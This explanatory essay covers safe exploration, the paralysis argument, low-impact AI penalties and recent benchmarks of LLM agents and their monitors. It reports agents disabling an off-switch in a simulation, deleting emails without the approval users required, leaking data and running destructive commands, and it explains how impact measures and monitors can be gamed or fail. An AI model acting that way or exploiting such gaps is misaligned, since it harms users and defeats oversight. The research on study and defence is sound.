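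Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only if it can probably get home again. Suppose somebody may recall the agent at an unpredictable moment. A way of exploring, π_o, is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

$$\Pr\{\text{the agent gets home}\mid \text{it follows } \pi_o \text{ until the recall, then } \pi_r\}\ge\delta$$

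Here δ is the required chance of success, and the probability includes the agent's uncertainty about the terrain. The agent must have some beliefs about places it hasn't visited, from sensors or a rough map, or it would have no reason to prefer one direction to another.

The agent needs one return policy that works often enough across all the maps it considers possible. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough if it could be either up or left and the agent can't tell which. Using an average map is also a mistake. Suppose a door either always locks behind a robot or never does, with equal probability. On the average map, the door opens half the time, so a robot that kept trying would be sure to get out, but the real robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

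Moldovan and Abbeel also show that when some risk is acceptable, labelling states safe or unsafe is not enough, because the risk depends on how many times a state is visited. If a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, crossing it once meets a required safety level of 98%, but a robot that crosses it 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It never accepts an unsafe policy but may reject a safe one. In one small example, it overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

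They tested the method on a rover in a simulation of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain had fallen.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
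| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98% chance of return on the average map did just as badly. Later work reduced the computation needed for such guarantees. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method for systems whose actions have predictable results, which starts from a few places known to be safe and expands outwards.

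Requiring that an explorer be able to return protects the explorer but not necessarily anything else. A rover that crushes an instrument on its way out and then drives home meets this requirement, unless the designer adds the instrument to the specification.

### Agents that try everything

An agent that refuses to risk traps may miss something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens to agents that never accept missing out. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually become as good as they can be from where it is. The strong version requires this at every late step, and the weak version only on average.

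They assume that the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum possible reward forever. Under this assumption, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it, with probability one. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof goes roughly as follows:

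1. Suppose some course of action is open to the agent again and again, but the agent tries it only a finite number of times, say seven.
2. Imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that an eighth try brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the eighth try, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world it keeps passing up the best option, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.
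4. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If one course of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying it each time, it will eventually be destroyed.

The weak version has a similar result. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem is a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal, at least where destruction is possible. It doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some worlds in advance, or to one that decides a further test isn't worth the risk. In an example from Cohen et al., an agent can always get a reward of 0.5 per step, or it can try an action that gives no reward but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. A first try is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 against 0.5. After a failure at step 100, another try is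 worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may never find the better option.

Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over tends to zero, while its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. Mentee is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

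### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell asked in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) how often such an agent has to consult its mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Let μₜ be the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's.

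The first result is negative. If the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor tends to zero, then in the worst case its regret tends to one, so the mentor is safe but the agent almost certainly isn't. Suppose situations are random points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the right choice between two actions varies from section to section with no pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 risk, and half that on average, the agent's chance of survival is only about 1 in 77,000.

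The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour has a pattern that an ordinary learning program could pick up. It also needs an assumption called *local generalization*, that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, the assumption is

$$|\mu_t(s,\pi(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states and L is a constant. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm usually carries about the same risk as one of 3 mm, so a doctor's advice about one is useful for the other.

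The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with irreversible changes. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven gets no credit for making the best of it. The agent first predicts the mentor's action. It takes that action only if the mentor has already chosen it in a state within a distance ε, and otherwise asks. It also asks at random moments, to improve its predictions. If n numbers describe each state, the expected regret and the expected number of questions are at most

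$$C\,L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\right)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

where C is a constant, d measures how hard the mentor's behaviour is to learn, σ measures how widely the states spread out, and D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. Regret here means lost reward. Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so the loss per step and the share of questions both tend to zero.

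Questions can become a smaller share of the steps because each answer about an unfamiliar state makes all its near neighbours familiar. Covering a region of width D takes roughly (D/ε)ⁿ answers. With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), that is Dⁿ × T^(n/(n+1)), which grows more slowly than T. The number of random questions, about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), also grows more slowly than T.

The agent still makes mistakes, but each one adds a risk of at most Lε. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) of them, so the total extra risk is about

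$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\times T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}=T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

This falls as T grows. A mistake can lose at most the reward from all the remaining steps, so the lost reward is at most about T times the extra risk.

The total risk is smaller for longer planned runs because the designer chooses a smaller ε for them, not because the risk falls during a run. The smaller ε makes the agent more careful from the first step. The choice of corridor in the infinite hall also depended on how many steps the person had to survive. As stated, the theorem covers runs of every finite length, but not an endless run.

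With many dimensions, the agent becomes independent very slowly. Ignoring the constants again, the share of questions is about T^(−1/(2n+2)):

| Numbers describing a state | Share of questions in a million steps | Share in a trillion steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Plaut and his co-authors say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm's guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a mentor who takes a small risk at every step passes that risk on to the agent. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

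The agent must also recognise unfamiliar states without error, which no existing detector can do reliably. If its description of a state omits the strength of the current, the lake and the calm stretch of river may look the same to it. The agent will then follow advice on the river that it received on the lake, when it should have asked again.

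## What if a rule forbids causing any distant harm?

So far, each specification has named the harm to avoid, such as hitting a wall or going over a weir. A rule could instead forbid any action that ever leads to someone being harmed, however long it takes and whatever happens in between. No disaster would be too distant for this rule to cover, but it would forbid almost everything, because nearly every action eventually leads to some harm.

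In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) find this fault in common moral beliefs. Consequentialists judge whether an act is right or wrong only by its outcomes. Non-consequentialists usually add constraints on doing harm, such as a rule against killing one person to save five. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if these constraints cover everything an act leads to, people should do as little as possible.

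### A drive to buy milk

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays or speeds up other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child later that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. That child grows up, affects the timing of other people's days and changes who is born next. Not every trip changes who is born, but every trip carries a significant risk of doing so, which is enough for the argument.

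Some of the new people will be in fatal crashes. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so the lifetime chance of being in a fatal one is about 1%. Once the trip has replaced 100 motorists with 100 others, we can expect about one fatal crash that would not have happened otherwise. The trip also prevents about one, because the original 100 motorists would have had a similar number. MacAskill and Mogensen think both numbers could eventually reach the thousands or even millions.

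The argument combines these facts with some moral beliefs:

1. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing the same harm.
2. The reason against harming one person is also stronger than the reason to give another an equal benefit. This helps explain why a driver may not run over somebody on a narrow path to reach five people who are about to drown.
3. Benefiting people is no better than allowing them to benefit. Somebody who could save one person with the last vial of a drug should let a colleague use it to save five.
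4. Everyday acts cause many later harms and benefits, which together matter far more than the immediate effects.
5. Nobody has reason to expect the later benefits of going out to exceed the harms, or to expect a better or worse future from staying at home.
6. If a person sits still, the later harms are ones that the person merely allows.

Suppose that a death one causes counts w times as much as a death one allows, with w greater than 1, and that a life saved counts as 1 either way. If N deaths and N rescues are expected in both cases, the totals are

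$$\text{drive: } N-wN=-(w-1)N\qquad\qquad\text{stay: } N-N=0$$

With w = 2 and N = 1,000, driving is worse by the equivalent of 1,000 deaths, which a pint of milk can't outweigh. Even rescuing a child may not outweigh it, because the effects of the child's life and descendants then add to N. Retreating to a bomb shelter doesn't help either, because buying it, stocking it and travelling there would also have distant effects.

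An earlier version of the argument, by the philosopher Howard Nye, relied on chaos theory. MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos a distraction, because small differences can have lasting effects in systems that aren't chaotic. Their argument assumes only that small changes in timing can change who is conceived.

### Which premise is wrong?

MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend sitting still until one starves. They regard the conclusion as absurd and ask what non-consequentialists should give up.

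James Lenman, another philosopher, holds that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee, including the remote effects at issue here. But "foresee" is hard to define. If it meant knowing that a harm will happen, the rule would let people gamble with other people's lives. If it meant that the harm is more likely than some fixed threshold, the rule would ignore how bad the harm is. With a threshold of one in a million, it would allow someone to press a button that brings a small benefit but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing somebody. It would also allow this if the same chance were of killing a million people, which seems clearly wrong. Lowering the threshold as the harm grows avoids this problem, but it means weighing harms by their probability, as the Paralysis Argument does.

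According to other objections, remote harms matter but the shopper doesn't *do* them. A crash decades later involves many other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The dictator will choose to commit the murders, and would buy the weapons elsewhere if the trader refused, yet the sale still seems wrong. This defeats a general exemption for harm that passes through other people's choices. It is a weaker objection to a narrower exemption, because the arms trader knows what the weapons are for, while the shopper has no particular crash in mind.

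They argue that the length and complexity of the causal chain don't excuse the shopper either. Suppose a stage magician has a box containing millions of hidden mechanisms, and if someone presses its button, a person in the front row will die. Whoever presses the button does harm, even if nobody knows how the box works.

Sitting still may also count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves, staying put seems to count as killing. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not sure their argument requires stillness, but they suspect that the alternative, such as a life without plans or intentions, would be almost as unappealing.

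Another objection is that the trip harms fewer people than it affects. On one account, an act harms people only if they would otherwise have been better off, so it can't harm anyone who exists because of it. But most of the people the new motorists injure would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected owes their existence to the trip.

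### Risks that balance for each person

A more promising reply is based on each person's prospects before the trip. For any particular person, the drive is as likely to prevent a fatal crash as to cause one, and the driver gets some milk. If nobody is worse off in expectation, perhaps nobody has grounds for complaint. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) proposes a similar view: when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, w in the calculation above falls to 1, and the difference between driving and staying disappears.

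MacAskill and Mogensen had discussed a similar reply and rejected it, using a thought experiment about an ambulance. The ambulance's computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. They think it would still be wrong for the town to use it, for the same reason that it is wrong for the driver to run over the person on the path.

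Unruh's principle seems to remove the special objection to that ambulance. It may also remove the objection to another of their examples, magic dice that pay $1 per roll but kill somebody on a high number and save somebody on a low one. If the victim and the person saved are equally likely to be anyone, a roll raises nobody's overall risk. Many people would still refuse to roll. Even so, her view explains why buying milk differs from driving along the path, where one identifiable person faces almost certain death.

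Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, considers a different restriction, which David O'Brien suggested to him. It would limit the first two premises to harms that people intend or use as a means, which the doctrine of double effect specially constrains. The rule would then no longer restrict the shopper, who intends no crashes. But the driver on the narrow path doesn't intend the pedestrian's death either, so the rule would also no longer forbid running that person over to save five. Chappell acknowledges this problem. He suspects that people's intuitions here mostly respond to how noticeable the victim is, which would be a poor reason to treat near and distant victims differently.

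MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to act for the benefit of the very distant future, such as by working to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. Such work might do enough expected good to make up for the extra weight given to harms. As Southan explains in *Summary*, this works only if large enough benefits can justify doing harm. With w = 2 and N = 1,000, an act would have to prevent over 1,000 more deaths than it caused. This permits some activity but not an ordinary life, since even a trip to buy milk would have to benefit the very distant future.

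### Asking an AI to change as little as possible

Designers of AI systems run into the same problem when they try to prevent side effects that they can't list in advance. An AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest giving the AI a penalty for changing the world, so that it maximizes

$$U=u-\mu R$$

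where u measures success at the task, R is the size of the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. If R counted every physical change, no useful action would pass, since even the heat from a computer moves air around the planet. The designer therefore has to choose a *baseline* to compare the world with and decide which differences count.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. They describe both worlds by millions or billions of broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one possible combination of these facts, the penalty is the largest difference in probability:

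$$R=\max_V\,\big|P(V\mid \text{on})-P(V\mid \text{off})\big|$$

Chaotic effects count only if they change these probabilities. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter in a very close election, and serving apricots instead of biscuits causes Alice to win. If the AI can't tell how breakfast will affect the vote, Alice's chance is 50% whether the AI is on or off, so the election adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI knows that apricots will elect her and serves them, her chance rises from 50% to 100%, and the measured impact is large.

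This avoids some of the paralysis, but perhaps not enough. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of anything the AI did could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs. The AI might then do nothing while μ is high and become dangerous as soon as μ is low enough for it to act, with no safe setting in between.

The choice of baseline can also produce bizarre incentives. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

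### Counting lost options

Instead of penalising every change, one can penalise the loss of options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the states that an agent can reach now with those it could reach from the baseline. If s is the present state and s′ the baseline, the penalty is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\rho(s';x)-\rho(s;x),\,0\big)$$

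where 𝒮 is the set of all states and ρ(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 (never) to 1. If there are 100 states and breaking a vase makes 40 of them unreachable that were fully reachable before, the penalty is 0.4.

They tested three baselines in small simulated worlds:

- *The starting state.* The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would remove options.
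- *The world if the agent had never acted.* An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward, then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened without it. This occurred when the penalty also counted states that had become slower to reach.
- *The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action.* This stepwise baseline avoided both faults.

A simple stepwise comparison, however, can miss delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty. Krakovna and her co-authors correct this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing further, both with and without the latest action.

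Krakovna later came to oppose the stepwise baseline, as she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping. At the next step, the baseline is a house left open to wind and burglars, so the measure penalises the robot for closing the door. She now leans towards the baseline in which the agent never acted, but considers the right choice an open problem.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which measures options by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The penalty for action a in state s is

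$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where Qᵢ is the best expected long-run score on goal i after the given action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so that an agent has less to gain from avoiding shutdown. In simple simulations, as few as five randomly chosen goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

This measure can also miss delayed effects. In one test, an agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. With the version of the method that compared single steps, the agent disabled the switch. If staying on is the only other goal, and the discount factor is 0.996 as in their experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. The penalty is small because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch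 at the next step. Turner and his co-authors suggest simulating further ahead, but that again requires choosing how far.

### Butterfly effects on purpose

In a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna argued that impact measures based on options may work despite chaos. No agent can preserve exact states, since every action, including inaction, leads to a different arrangement of air molecules. But smashing a vase makes it harder to have a vase, whatever the weather. This approach works only if the goals used in the measure concern things people care about. Krakovna warned that randomly chosen goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

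Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, doubted that anyone could choose suitable goals without teaching the AI a good deal about human values. He suggested that designers who had done that could have the AI pursue those values and drop the impact measure. Krakovna thought choosing the goals would be easier than teaching human values in full.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (Filan, 2019) describes an AI that has to cool a data centre, which it could do normally or by bringing on an ice age. Either choice would change the position of almost every air molecule, so a measure that counts displaced molecules can't distinguish them, but one based on regional averages can. The AI could also direct hurricanes at industrial countries to stop their greenhouse gas emissions, without changing the number of hurricanes worldwide. Arbital uses the term *chaotic permissiveness*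 for this loophole, in which an AI is free to arrange the atmosphere to suit its goal because any action would rearrange it anyway.

Exempting butterfly effects from the penalty could therefore encourage an AI to cause them deliberately. The easiest remedy Krakovna saw was to restrict the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful. Chaos limits how precisely an AI could control distant events, but AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. An AI might still be able to make hurricanes more common in a region, even if it couldn't choose the date of one.

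Armstrong and Levinstein's measure would penalise this if its list of facts included where hurricanes strike, because the AI's own forecast would show the difference. But they want the election breakfast to count as low impact, since many small things could swing such a close vote. Filan is less sure, because an AI free to settle many close calls could have a great deal of influence. If it could foresee the effect of each breakfast, it could choose the winners of ten tied elections in a row, a result chance would produce only once in 1,024 times.

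### Choosing what to ignore

A usable rule has to ignore some remote harm, and each way of doing so lets something through.

| What the rule does | A harm it may allow |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million | a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people |
| Ignores outcomes that the agent can't foresee | harm that a better-informed agent would have expected |
| Limits the added risk to each person to one in a million | killing 8,000 people chosen at random from eight billion |
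| Ignores harm for which others are responsible | murders committed with weapons the agent sold |
| Applies special constraints only to intended harm | running over one person on the way to save five |
| Penalises only lost options | pain that leaves no lasting damage |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) counts only the harms that a vehicle is responsible for. This works reasonably well on roads because other drivers have known duties, and any harm from their mistakes usually occurs within seconds.

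Combining two limits rules out some harmful actions that one limit alone would allow. Suppose an action must not noticeably raise the total expected deaths compared with doing nothing, and must not raise any one person's risk of death by more than one in a million. The milk run passes because the later deaths it causes and prevents balance in expectation. Killing 8,000 people at random fails the limit on total deaths, and running over the person on the path fails the limit on individual risk. Buying the special ambulance still passes, and so do the magic dice if they are equally likely to kill or save anyone.

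Both limits also depend on an estimate of the risks. If the boat crew's chart omitted the weir, the crew would keep passing both tests until it reached the rapids.

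## Do present AI agents fail in this way?

In tests, AI agents do cause harm through series of harmless-looking steps, even when nobody is trying to trick them. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that uses tools to carry out a task. It takes an action, such as opening a file, running code or sending an email, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Some of these agents end up in unrecoverable states. More often, a safe action remains available until the last moment, and the agent or its monitor fails because it has lost track of an earlier event.

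### Reading a file, then sending an email

Suppose somebody asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some messages, saves its notes and sends them through an outside email service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they leak private data if the notes contain customers' personal details.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks of this general kind in a simulated workspace. They collected 357 runs, averaging about eight steps each. After each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used twelve rules to convert this record into one of five risk levels. For example, a run reached the level "violated" if the agent had read sensitive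 data, used the network and done something irreversible.

They then treated the risk level as a *Markov chain*, a system in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. From 285 of the runs, they estimated how likely an agent is to move between levels in one step:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
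| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps by going there directly, by staying mild for one step, or by passing through the elevated level. The chance is therefore about

$$0.13+0.74\times0.13+0.13\times0.07\approx 23.5\%$$

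Over five steps it is 46%, and over an unlimited number of steps it is 100%, from every level.

The last figure follows from how Dhodapkar and Pishori defined the states, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The records of data and tools can only go up, a violation is permanent, and the chain has no state for a finished task. The model therefore treats an agent that has harmlessly completed its work as still running and still at risk, so it eventually reaches a violation. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, so they concentrate on the next few steps.

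The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a *point of no return* if the agent has more than an 85% chance of a violation within the next five steps. Only communication tasks had such points. The term describes what an agent will probably do, so an agent at a point of no return can still avoid the violation. For example, an agent that has read a customer's file can leave the details out of its email, or ask somebody before sending it.

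The labels probably exaggerate the number of leaks. Fixed rules labelled 85% of steps based on the tool and the sensitivity of the file, and another LLM labelled the rest. Neither method could tell whether an agent had removed personal details from an email before sending it. An agent that removed them all could still count as a violator, so the communication runs did not necessarily all leak private data.

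Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that looks up the five-level chain for the type of task at hand and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation gets too high. They tested it on the other 72 runs, 38 of which had a violation:

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| LLM judge that looks at one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
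| LLM judge that also gets the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov chain for each type of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The Markov monitor warned 3.7 steps ahead on average. But it used the same rules as the labels, while the judges had to infer what counted as a violation. It also had the type of task as an input, which is almost enough by itself to identify the violations. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, and no others, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). So it is unclear how much the forecasting contributed.

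A monitor can prevent this kind of leak without a forecast if it keeps a record of past actions. Schneider's monitor, which stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file, needs only such a record. A monitor that has recorded an agent reading private data can inspect or block the email when the agent tries to send it. A judge that looks at only one step has no such record, so the email looks like any other.

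### Rules the user stated long ago

An agent can also lose track of its instructions. Shen and colleagues, who proved that failure is certain if the risks add up to infinity, measured how often this happens. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the agent complies. After many exchanges about other things, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

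The researchers built 103 scenarios involving email, finance, files and other everyday computer uses, and ran each in four versions. The versions differed in whether the conversation before the user returned to the task was short or long, and whether the user then repeated the rule. The task, the rule and the tools stayed the same. Even the long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a small part of what such models can take in.

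This design separates overlooking a rule from being unable to follow it. Shen and his co-authors count a failure, which they call GHOST, only if, after a long conversation, the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the user doesn't. They ran every version five times, which gave 515 matched pairs per model.

| Model | Unsafe: long conversation, rule repeated | Unsafe: short conversation, rule not repeated | Unsafe: long conversation, rule not repeated | GHOST rate |
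| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 4.9% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

With GPT-5.5, neither a long conversation nor an unrepeated rule did much harm alone, but together they made unsafe completions twelve times as common. The 95% confidence interval for its GHOST rate is 6.4% to 17.1%. After a long conversation, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13% of tasks safely even when the user repeated the rule. Its GHOST rate is fairly low only because this left few failures that could qualify.

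Shen and his co-authors propose a remedy with two parts. First, an LLM stores each safety rule with the tasks it covers and the actions that trigger it, and adds the rule to the instructions when a related task comes up. Second, a fixed program checks each action before it takes effect. If a required step is missing, such as asking for approval, the program either has that step carried out or blocks the action.

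With both parts of the guard in place, the GHOST rate fell to zero for GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, while the other four models still had rates between 0.2% and 3.3%. GPT-5.5's safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so its drop did not come from refusing tasks. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules alone cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, the audit alone cut them to 2.1%, and the two together cut them to 1.9%. A reminder in the prompt cut them only to 28.0%.

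Zero failures in 515 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6% per task, even if we treat the runs as independent. At that rate, an agent would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 500 tasks. The audit program can also enforce the rule only if the LLM has stored it. If it has, checking the next action is enough, because deleting an email without approval breaks the rule immediately.

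### Hazards in the workspace

Sometimes nobody states the rule, and the agent has to work it out from its surroundings. For example, resetting a database is routine on a test system but catastrophic on a live one. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 716 programming tasks in realistic project folders and judged the models by what they did to the files, data and permissions.

In some tasks, the agent could choose between a careful method and a destructive one, such as making a small change to a database or resetting all of it. In others, a note or a settings file showed that the obvious way to carry out the request would be dangerous. Every model caused harm in more than 54% of runs, and none completed more than 31.0% of the tasks safely.

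These figures are much higher than we should expect in everyday use, because every task contained a hazard. They also cover tasks in which somebody had hidden malicious instructions in the project. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which scores well-meaning and hostile users separately, likewise finds that current agents give too little attention to safety in long tasks.

### When a monitor should step in

A monitor must step in early enough to prevent harm, but not so early that it stops useful work. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can find the right moment. They generated 1,139 runs in which a simulated agent, told to put efficiency before safety, gradually moves toward causing harm without any attacker. In each run they marked the turn with the first sign of danger and the turn after which the harm would be irreversible. In one run, the first sign is a label marking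 some files as critical, and the second marked turn is when the agent skips the confirmation and deletes them in bulk.

Sixteen models followed each run turn by turn and were asked to interrupt between the two marks. The best, GPT-4o, did this and named the right kind of hazard in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. The low rate of late stops is weak evidence that the models monitor well, because every run was heading for trouble, and a monitor that stopped every agent on the first turn would never be late.

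Alarming words caused some of the early stops. When the team replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 runs. QwQ-32B, which had stopped too early about as often, made the same change in only 27. Smaller models also did poorly when a hazard, such as an overheated steriliser with pressure building up, was described without alarming words.

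Another approach is to judge the run as a whole, as Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *TRACE*, although their cases largely involve harmful intent.

### Warnings based on probabilities

A monitor can calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe instead of asking an LLM for its opinion. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household robot that is cooking when somebody asks it to fetch a parcel. A safety rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot walks out, it has not yet broken the rule, but the risk that it will has gone up.

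The designers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. They then estimate the chance of moving from state i to state j from past runs:

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

Here nᵢ is the number of recorded steps from state i, nᵢⱼ is the number of those that led to state j, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the designers consider possible. The added 1 gives every possible step some probability, even if it never occurred in the records. For example, if there are ten recorded steps from a state with three possible next states, a next state that never followed it gets a probability of 1/13, or about 8%.

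While the robot works, the monitor calculates the probability that it never reaches an unsafe state. If this falls below the required threshold, for example 0.86 when 0.9 is required, the monitor adds a warning to the robot's instructions, and the robot can then turn off the stove before it leaves. In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, these warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

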